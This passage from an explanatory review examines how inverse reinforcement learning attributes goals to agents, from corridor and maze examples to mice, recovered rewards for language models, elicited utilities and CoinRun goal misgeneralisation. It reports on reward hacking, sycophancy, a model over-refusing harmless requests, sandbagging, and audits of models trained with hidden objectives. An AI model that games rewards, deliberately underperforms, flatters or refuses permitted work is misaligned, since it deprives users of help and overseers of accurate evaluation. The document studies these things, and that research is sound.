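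The test can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same actions. The coin reward and the cell 5 reward score exactly the same, and the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust describe predicts as well as the policy it restates. Rewards that predict different actions may still be hard to distinguish. If the agent is a noisy coin-seeker with β = 1, the coin reward predicts its actions better than the reward for moving right by only about 0.04 bits per step, averaged over the five cells. After 100 steps, the record would typically be about 12 times as probable under the coin reward as under the reward for moving right.

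A harder test is to change the environment and see whether the predictions still hold. Analysts should write down their predictions first, because some reward will always fit the new behaviour afterwards. An unfaithful reward can pass if it predicts the same behaviour as the real goal in the environment we chose, as the reward for cells 1 and 5 did in the seven-cell corridor. A faithful reward can fail if the agent doesn't know what has changed.

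### The retraining test

Another approach is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and check whether it behaves like the original. Researchers have tested learned rewards this way since the earliest work on IRL. If the new agent does behave like the original, the recovered reward is sufficient to produce similar behaviour with that training method in that environment.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on several learned rewards in a simulated maze, where the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They then moved the wall and trained new agents again. The table gives the average return under the true reward (values nearer zero are better) and the EPIC distances for the mixture of random and expert steps.

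| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

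The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the steps those policies took, but they misled a new agent that had to find its own way. The method had therefore learned to imitate the behavior without recovering the goal behind it, which only became clear through retraining.

A failure doesn't always mean the reward is wrong, though. Jenner and Gleave note that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from without changing the best policy, so two equivalent rewards may get different results.

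The more serious problem for goal attribution is that wrong rewards can pass this test. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option. Similarly, in the corridor, if the real agent is pursuing the coin and IRL returns a reward for cell 5, a new agent trained on that reward walks right and stays in cell 5, matching the real agent perfectly as long as the coin never moves.

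Moving the coin after retraining may not reveal that the recovered reward is wrong. Suppose again that engineers trained the original agent to fetch the coin, always in cell 5, and that it learned only to move right. IRL returns the coin reward. We train a fresh agent on that reward in the same corridor, and it also learns only to move right. When we move the coin to cell 1, both agents walk right, so the coin reward passes the test although neither agent is pursuing the coin. Passing shows only that the coin reward could have been the training reward.

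To avoid this, we can vary the coin's position while training the fresh agent, or skip training and calculate the best actions under the recovered reward. Either way, the coin reward predicts that the agent will go left when the coin is in cell 1, so the original agent's walk to the right is evidence against that reward.

### Rewards written as code

If a reward is a short program, anyone who can read code can see what it rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) recovers rewards in this form. A language model reads recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. It then revises them over many rounds, using situations that the current program scored incorrectly. The search keeps the programs that best separate the expert's states from the others.

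Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert recordings per task, the programs scored every expert state above every other state, including in recordings held out from training. Sapora and colleagues then ran the retraining test. For some of the tasks, the table compares the success rates of agents trained on the true reward with those of agents trained on the recovered program.

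| Task | True reward | Recovered program |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others | 9% | 9% |
| Move two balls to each other's rooms | 0% | 0% |

The matching-door result shows that a program can separate the recorded states perfectly and still be a poor reward to train on. The last two rows are hardly informative because agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward.

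The programs were readable even when they were wrong. For the two-door task, the language model often proposed a program that ignored the order of the doors. For the two-ball task, some programs checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, but not where it had dropped them. The search had little data for rejecting such programs, because in BabyAI it counted only the last state of each expert recording as a good example, and a randomly acting agent seldom opens both doors in either order.

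An earlier version of one published program gave the full reward of 100 whenever the target object was no longer visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Later rounds replaced this rule with a check that the target was directly in front of the agent. The original rule is close to the shortcut that Michaud and colleagues found in their grid-world network, but they needed a saliency map and hand-edited pictures to find theirs, while this one can be found by reading the code.

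Readable code therefore makes errors easier to find, provided that the reader already knows the task. A reader trying to find out what an unfamiliar agent is pursuing would have no instruction to compare the program with, so a tidy function that rewards opening both doors might seem convincing. The language model may make this worse, since it presumably writes programs for goals that people commonly have.

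A readable reward isn't always usable for training. In the two-door task, a new agent trained on a correct reward program could still get stuck partway. The agent learned the task once the language model added intermediate rewards, so the same goal could pass or fail the retraining test depending on these intermediate rewards.

### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Researchers can also check a recovered reward against what they know about the agent's goal from a source other than its behaviour. Animal experiments allow this because experimenters can make an animal thirsty.

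In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let 20 mice explore a dark maze for seven hours each. The maze branches six times between its entrance and its 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them at most one drop of water every 90 seconds. The other ten had water in their home cage and got none from the port.

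Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, applied IRL to these recordings. A mouse's goals change as it drinks and tires, so they let the reward change over time:

r_t(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + α₂,ₜu₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a reward to each of the 127 junctions and dead ends, and each weight α is how much that map counts at time t. The model was fitted to the two groups separately, and a fifth of the paths were held back to choose the number of maps and test the predictions.

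Two maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map gave high reward to the water port and the other to the entrance to the home cage. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding than water. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map gave some reward to places throughout the maze and very little to home, so Ashwood and colleagues called it "explore". For these mice, the water port was worth no more than an average location. In both groups, the changing reward predicted the held-back paths much better than two standard IRL methods with a fixed reward.

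This is evidence that the method responds to what the animals want. Each group serves as a null model for the other because their goals are known to differ. A method that assigned high reward to that dead end for every mouse would have failed the test. Yamaguchi and colleagues made a similar comparison between fed and starved worms.

But only the thirsty mice ever got water from the port, so the two groups' maps might differ because of that experience rather than thirst. A mouse that had learned a six-turn route by repetition would produce the same bright spot as one that was thinking of water. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of the later runs to the port came during the 90-second wait, when it gave no water. When they rotated the maze under four of the mice, three went straight to the real port, and the fourth did so after one visit to the place where the rotated scents and marks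 would have led. The mice therefore weren't just following a trail, but they could still have been repeating a memorised series of turns.

The choice of data also weakens the check. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar paths from each group, out of the hundred or more that each mouse made. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) regard this need for similar paths as a serious limitation. The selection might have made the maps clearer than the mice's overall behaviour justifies. Counting visits to the port would probably have distinguished the groups without IRL.

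Manipulating thirst also can't validate the other maps, because nobody manipulated the mice's drive to explore or go home. The explore map is the more doubtful, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple rules for turning at each junction, with no memory of places visited, largely explain how the mice explored. Ashwood and colleagues compared their method with random movement and other IRL methods, but not with rules like these. A fair test would be to simulate mice that follow the turning rules, run the same IRL method on them, and see whether an explore map appears.

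A later method, in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), assumes that a mouse switches abruptly between goals instead of shifting gradually. It predicted held-out paths better than Ashwood and colleagues' method in both groups, and it again found that thirsty mice headed first for water and then for home. The paper labels the second goal "tired", but that is the researchers' interpretation, since the map shows only where the mice went. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage, which would be unusual for a tired animal.

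The number of goals also depends on the method. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) finds three for the thirsty mice: water, home and exploration. The two earlier studies settled on only water and home. The paper uses three partly because adding more improved predictions little, and partly because drinking and going home were obvious events that matched two of the goals, leaving exploration as the third.

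*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) correlates its recovered reward maps with a "perfect" map, which has a single peak at the water port or at home, and with a map of random numbers. The recovered maps matched the perfect one well. But the researchers based the perfect map on their own idea of what a thirsty mouse wants, so the match measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness. Plain correlation would also penalise a map that differed from the perfect one only by reward shaping.

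Brain recordings may provide a more independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation between rewards inferred from the spontaneous movements of mice and their dopamine levels, measured at the same time. In earlier work, an artificial agent trained with dopamine as its reward reproduced the way mice move from one action to the next. However, the method assumes that rewards have a lopsided distribution because dopamine signals do, and this assumption accounts for part of the resemblance. A correlation with dopamine also doesn't show what outcome the animal was pursuing.

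*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) extended IRL to mice hunting crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. Its models predicted held-back actions and generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. These tests are stricter than predicting one step at a time, but a good model of the animals' habits could also pass them.

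Researchers could run a sharper experiment in the labyrinth by giving some thirsty mice a dry port and some well-watered mice a working one, which would separate thirst from experience of the port. They could also let a thirsty mouse learn the route, give it all the water it wants in its cage, and then open the maze. If the recovered reward for water explains the runs to the port, the mouse should make few of them on its first trip into the maze, before it can learn anything new.

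## What do rewards recovered from language models show?

Researchers can choose the reward they train a language model on, so they can check a recovered reward against it. In the usual experiment, they train a model on a known reward and withhold that reward from an IRL method. The method recovers a reward by comparing the trained model's outputs with those of the model before this training, and the researchers then compare the recovered reward with the known one. Many also run the retraining test, starting again from the earlier model.

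### Why the contrast estimates a log-ratio

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the same probability after training. Training tries to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − λ KL(π, π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so R(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Rearranging gives

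R(x, y)/λ = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely the other half. The reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one, and λ = 0.5. The best trained model is polite 88 per cent of the time. The log-ratios are log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43. They differ by 2, which is the difference in reward divided by λ.

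Beigi and colleagues estimate this ratio by training a network to pick out one response from the trained model among K responses from the original. If response i is the one from the trained model, the probability of the whole set is π(yᵢ|x) times the product of π₀ over the other responses. This equals π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x) times the product of π₀ over all the responses, and that product is the same for every i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i came from the trained model is therefore proportional to π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x). If the network assigns each response a probability proportional to exp(score), the best possible score is the log-ratio plus any number that depends only on the prompt.

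When a whole response counts as a single action, potential shaping only adds the same number to the reward of every response to a given prompt. This never changes which response is best, but it means we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a response to one prompt earned more than a response to another.

The formula also limits what a recovered reward can mean. Any two models have a log-ratio, whatever made them different. If someone had only trained the second model to copy poems, the same method would return a reward for poetry. The ratio also covers only what changed, so if the original model already refused to explain how to build a bomb and training left that alone, the recovered reward doesn't reflect that refusal. This reward restates the difference between two policies, much as the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust describe restates a single policy. It equals the hidden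 reward only if training reached the maximum.

### When the labels supply the answer

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used maximum margin IRL to try to recover a reward from the models, representing it as a weighted sum of a language model's internal features.

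The recovered rewards were tested on 500 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of which people had labelled toxic. The main accuracy figures were 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the original reward.

The choice of training data makes these results hard to interpret. The method, as outlined, contrasts non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before training. In the main experiment, each round of training draws 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from 1,500 labelled Jigsaw comments. Both setups sort the data by toxicity before IRL begins. Suppose training had only made the model's replies shorter. Random samples from before and after would differ in length, but if we kept only toxic samples from before and non-toxic ones from after, the method would still return a reward for avoiding toxicity.

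The retraining test's results on a separate set of prompts add to this suspicion. The table shows how often each model's continuations were toxic.

| Model | Before training | Trained on original reward | Trained on recovered reward | Trained on reward from a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Training hardly changed the larger model, so its behaviour contained little information about the hidden reward, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate. The information probably came from the labels and from what the features already encoded about language. The close match between 22.2 and 22.3 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the model would have come within 1.5 points without any training.

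It's also odd for a recovered reward to beat the original at predicting the labels. The trained model learned about toxicity from the original reward, mistakes included, so a faithful reconstruction should contain many of the same mistakes, but an appendix shows that it doesn't. The larger model's recovered reward caught 95.2 per cent of toxic test comments and passed 74.0 per cent of the others, for an accuracy of 84.6 per cent, which is below the headline figure. It agreed with the original reward on 72.0 per cent of comments and was right where the original was wrong on another 14.6 per cent, which implies that the original was right about 83 per cent of the time. Two unrelated toxicity detectors with these accuracies would agree on 70 to 73 per cent of comments, so the recovered reward resembles the original about as much as any other detector of similar quality would.

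The failed runs in the table are the best evidence that the method responds to the models. In these runs, training had barely changed how toxic the outputs were, and the reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test comment as non-toxic. This suggests that at least these runs used the models' own outputs. The useless reward still agreed with the original on 64.2 per cent of comments, because the original classifies that many as non-toxic. That figure is the baseline for judging agreement of 72.0 per cent.

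Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the 60 rewards that one run produced, one after each pass of training. Eight of them classified comments about equally well, but some of the eight gave large penalties to toxic comments and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. At least some of this variety is not meaningful, because rewards that differ only by a constant are equivalent. For example, a reward of 1 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text is equivalent to a reward of 0 and −1. The researchers see the variety as a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference, but all 60 rewards came from the same data.

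### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) improve on this design in *The Alignment Auditor*. They give the original and detoxified models the same prompt and compare their continuations, without requiring one to be toxic. They also use Bayesian IRL to get a distribution over rewards.

Each reward in the distribution is a weighted sum of features, R(y) = θ·φ(y). The features φ(y) are averages of a language model's internal states, which stay fixed. The prior treats every feature alike. For each pair of continuations, the method assumes that the detoxified model's output y⁺ beats the original's output y⁻ with probability

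p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ)),

where Δφ = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) and α is a fixed number. This is the same guessing game with K = 1, so the method again estimates a log-ratio, though only one that a weighted sum of these features can express.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the recovered reward gave the detoxified model's output the higher score in 75 per cent of pairs. On a set of high-risk prompts, at most 26 per cent of any original model's continuations were toxic. If the pairs were similar, a reward that responded only to outright toxicity would rank about a quarter of them correctly and do no better than chance on the rest, for an accuracy of about 63 per cent. The recovered reward must therefore be responding to something else as well, perhaps milder hostility, which the hidden reward also penalised, or a side effect of training, such as a change in style. In a second experiment, with a hidden reward for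 helpfulness, accuracy was 73 per cent.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the distribution's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. This fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. They take this narrowing as evidence that the method is removing non-identifiability. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent.

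The fall in the log-determinant is less dramatic than it sounds because it is spread over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 components. If there is one weight for each component, the average variance fell by about 29 per cent.

The distribution would also have narrowed if the method had learned nothing. In the approximation that Bou and colleagues use, each pair adds the average value of

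α² p(1 − p)(Δφᵢ)²

to the precision of weight i, which is 1 divided by its variance. This quantity is never negative, so more pairs always make the distribution narrower. It is largest when p = 0.5. If we swapped the two outputs in each pair at random, as a null model, the method could do no better than p = 0.5 and the distribution would narrow faster, if anything.

The approximation also hides some of the ambiguity within the features. Suppose hostile words and exclamation marks always appear together in the training pairs. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it, so we can't tell which feature the trained model is avoiding. With a prior variance of 1 and enough pairs to add 100 to the precision of each weight, the correct variance of each is about 0.5. But the approximation treats the weights as independent and gives a variance of 0.01. An auditor would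 conclude with almost no doubt that both features matter equally.

Ambiguity outside the features is worse, because even an exact calculation would miss it. Suppose the hidden reward doesn't penalise an insult quoted in order to condemn it, but the fixed features don't register quotation. No setting of the weights can express that reward. With more data, the distribution narrows around the best available substitute, which may penalise all insults. In the corridor, if the features list only the agent's cell, the distribution would narrow around cell 5 even if the agent was following the coin. A narrow distribution shows which weights fit best if the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that poor features can hide the structure of a task.

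They also tested whether the distribution could expose shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into some of the text. The rewards in the distribution disagreed more about the text with keywords than about the rest. Ranking outputs by this disagreement separated the two groups with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking by a toxicity classifier's output scored at most 0.58.

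This is useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.989 with how far a text's features lay from the training data, largely because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. But a harmful shortcut is usually familiar. For example, a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes would look ordinary, so the method would be unlikely to flag it.

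The retraining results are the most informative part of the study because they revealed a fault in the first-round reward that accuracy on pairs had not shown. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on that reward, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing almost nothing. One continuation consisted of "Edit. And". With rewards from rounds two to five, the continuations were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward.

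Bou and colleagues credit the narrower distribution for the improvement. But the retraining used only the distribution's average, so its width can't have had a direct effect. The later averages drew on more data, which would be enough to explain the improvement.

### Copying a model without recovering its reward

Beigi and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five reward models. For each one, they recovered a reward with the guessing game (K = 4, about 50,000 prompts) and trained a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on the recovered reward. GPT-4 then judged whether this copy or the model trained on the original reward gave the better answer.

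| Hidden reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Same choice between two responses | Copy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the correlation is at least 0.89 in every case and win rates are within 2 points of 50 per cent. The results are still good, because the recovered reward is a separate network that had no access to the hidden one, and it ranks responses in much the same order.

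The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but was still 0.89 with 100,000. A larger network didn't raise it either. Some of the gap between 0.89 and 1 may come from the method. Training may also never have made the model follow the hidden reward exactly, in which case even a perfect account of the model's behaviour would have a correlation below 1 with that reward.

A win rate near 50 per cent shows that GPT-4 found the two models' answers about equally good, which could happen even if the answers were quite different. Beigi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the models, which tests similarity more directly. It was small, at 0.021 to 0.034, but the original model's divergence was only 0.046 in their comparison of methods.

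That comparison matters most for goal attribution. Beigi and colleagues tried two other ways of copying the trained model. Imitation learning trains the original model to reproduce the trained model's outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs outputs from the two models and makes the trained model's output more likely relative to the original's, without learning a separate reward.

| Model | Average hidden reward | Win rate | KL divergence from trained model |
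|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Imitation learning | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Retrained on recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

DPO made the best copy on all three measures. Beigi and colleagues expected this, because DPO skips the intermediate step of recovering a reward network, and their own aim was a reward that people could inspect. But they also conclude that their method faithfully recovers the trained model's objective, and the comparison can't support that. DPO does better on the retraining test without returning a reward network, so passing the test shows only that a recovered reward preserves the information about the model's behaviour, not that the model pursues that reward.

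A harder test, which none of these three studies ran, could use DPO as a benchmark. We could check whether the recovered reward and the DPO copy predict the trained model's choices in conditions that none of the pairs covered, such as a different language or a long task with tools. If the reward predicted those choices and the DPO copy didn't, the reward would have captured something beyond the recorded behaviour.

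The recovered reward did help to fix faults in models. Beigi and colleagues split it into thousands of features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what people wanted. For a model that was too cautious, these features included stock refusals and hedging phrases. Training against such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while the model refused harmful requests slightly more often. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the fault in advance, so it can't find a kind of hacking that nobody has thought of.

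### Utilities without an answer key

Other researchers look for preferences that nobody deliberately trained. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. A model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question ten times and in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome with

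P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if one outcome's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose it 92 per cent of the time.

The larger models' answers were highly consistent. If a model answered at random, a quarter of triples of options would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

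The case that these utilities are the models' own values depends on their consistency, because there is no hidden reward to compare them against. But a model can be just as consistent when it answers as someone else. Mazeika and colleagues also told a language model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The method found an orderly set of values for each simulated politician, but nobody would conclude that the model holds all of them. The values the method finds without such an instruction may likewise belong to a character, the assistant the model plays by default.

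Researchers also disagree about what an answer of "A" means. When models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because averaging over the two orders makes the utilities much better at predicting other answers. Indifferent people also have to pick something when forced to choose. However, averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the habit, since a utility can't explain a preference for a letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's probabilities as stable preferences only if two labels for the same option are equally likely.

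The results also depend on how the question is worded. The original prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world", which leaves it unclear whether the people in the other option die. When a critic made this explicit, GPT-4o's preferences between countries and religions became much weaker. The researchers replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't be the same. They agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and added that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but if a few sentences of reasoning can remove most of the bias, the tenfold exchange rate describes the answers the model gives without reasoning and is a poor guide to what it would do in a serious decision.

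Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, several phrasings and long stretches of computer code unrelated to the choices. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with the setting in which it was deployed.

Forcing a choice between two options may create some of the pattern. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that such questions make answers highly sensitive to framing, and gives models more responses to choose from. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) partly makes up for the lack of a known answer by describing outcomes in seven steps that vary in the amount of one desirable property. The right order is therefore clear in advance, and a model that breaks it is incoherent by any standard.

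Even almost perfectly ordered utilities may not carry over into a model's behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in the same way and checked whether saving more members of the same group always had a higher utility. The average rank correlation was 0.9998, yet the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. That gap matters more than the correlation when attributing goals, because a pursued goal has to affect what an agent does.

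### Honesty against kindness

A more modest approach starts from a theory of how people make a particular trade-off. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a psychological model of politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight answers, four descriptions and their negations. The model assumes that the probability of each answer rises with

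The speaker's utility is a weighted sum of how well an utterance conveys the truth, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it shows the balance between these two that the speaker wants to project.

Murthy and colleagues fitted a model that amounts to IRL with three features and a noisily optimal speaker. They estimated the feature weights from answers given by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Another parameter represents the balance between kindness and information that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Models with a small reasoning budget scored 0.23 higher on this parameter than models with no reasoning budget.

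The study has no hidden reward, but it varies the models' instructions in ways that should change the weights predictably. When the prompt told the models to be informative, the weight on truth rose. When it told them to make the listener feel good, that weight fell and the projected balance shifted towards kindness. These effects were stronger than in people given the same instructions. Two open models also put more weight on truth after training on a dataset that emphasises truthfulness than after training on one that emphasises harmlessness. So the weights track something that researchers can change from outside, as the water map did for thirsty and well-watered mice.

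The effect of the instruction to be kind fits the pattern less neatly. It mostly raised w₃, the weight on appearances, while the weight on the listener's feelings was low. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this combination is a signature of sycophancy, where a model tries to please instead of being truthful. That is plausible, but they haven't yet tried the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, where the correct answer would be known.

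Their check on new data was also lenient. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. Both sets of weights describe a speaker who balances these three aims, so the lower error doesn't show that the models have such aims. Murthy and colleagues accept that these may not be the goals that best describe language models. A fairer comparison would be with a table of how often people give each answer for each number of stars. A model that calls a one-star cake "not amazing" because people often do would get much the same weights as one that was weighing honesty against kindness.

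## Does the agent itself pursue what the reward says?

Most of the experiments on language models tested a recovered reward by measuring how closely it matched the training reward. That comparison is evidence about the agent's goal only if the agent learned to pursue the training reward, and an agent can earn nearly all of that reward without pursuing it.

### The corridor as a video game

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game that resembles our corridor. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. A program generated levels with different layouts, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised series of moves.

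When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. A goal-directedness score doesn't reveal this problem. In a grid-world test, Orseau and colleagues' method for distinguishing agents from devices gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a system that went to the wrong place and to one that found the goal wherever it was.

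The number of coins the agent collects can also overstate how much it wants them. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in much the same way and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent running to the end of a level will often touch a coin just because it is in the way. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by counting how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than it would have missed the invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

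An agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time, which favours "moving right". We made the same two changes to the corridor when we moved the coin and opened the end wall. In a bare corridor, "moving right" only restates what the agent does, but it is more informative in CoinRun, where the agent has to get past different obstacles in each level to keep moving right. The researchers don't claim that the agent represents this goal internally or searches for ways to achieve it.

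The training method pairs the actor, which chooses the moves, with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone who inferred the goal from the critic would conclude that the agent wanted to reach the wall, even though the actor ran straight through it.

The critic's estimates also help test whether the agent wanted the coin but didn't recognise it in an unfamiliar place. If so, the coin should still have affected the estimates at the end of the level, where it had always been during training. Yet across 950 images from the game, the estimates were about the same with and without a coin, even there. This is only indirect evidence about the actor, since the actor and critic had learned different things.

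Other experiments in the same study show how hard it can be to name an agent's goal correctly. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so "the line" would have been a poor description of its goal. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently come to pursue the keys for their own sake.

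### The same reward can teach different goals

What an agent learns to pursue depends on the situations it trains in as well as on the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

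The variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The mouse kept relying partly on location until that region was quite large.

A developer can also try to correct the goal after training. The 2023 CoinRun paper describes an agent that continued learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. Unlike the standard agent, it went back for coins it had passed.

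Even if we know that engineers rewarded an agent for getting the coin, we still need to know where the coin was during training, because two agents with the same training reward can behave almost identically in the original levels but pursue different things elsewhere.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

With CoinRun, the researchers could list the likely goals and rearrange the level to tell them apart, but such a list is harder to make for a language model. One approach is an audit, in which some researchers train a model to have a particular objective and others try to discover it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) used a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run an auditing game to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

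An audit can compare the auditors' answer with the objective the trainers planted, a check that most goal attribution lacks. The comparison is only valid if the model actually pursues that objective. Auditors who reported that the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin would have named the objective its trainers intended, but they would have been wrong. Before scoring the auditors, the trainers therefore have to show that the model pursues the planted objective in situations that the training didn't cover.

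How the auditors reach their answer also matters. If they search the training data and find thousands of examples that reward a certain behaviour, they have learned what the training encouraged, but they haven't shown that the model pursues it. An auditor who predicts the model's choices in a new situation, or changes those choices by editing something inside the model, has better evidence.

### Redirecting a mouse

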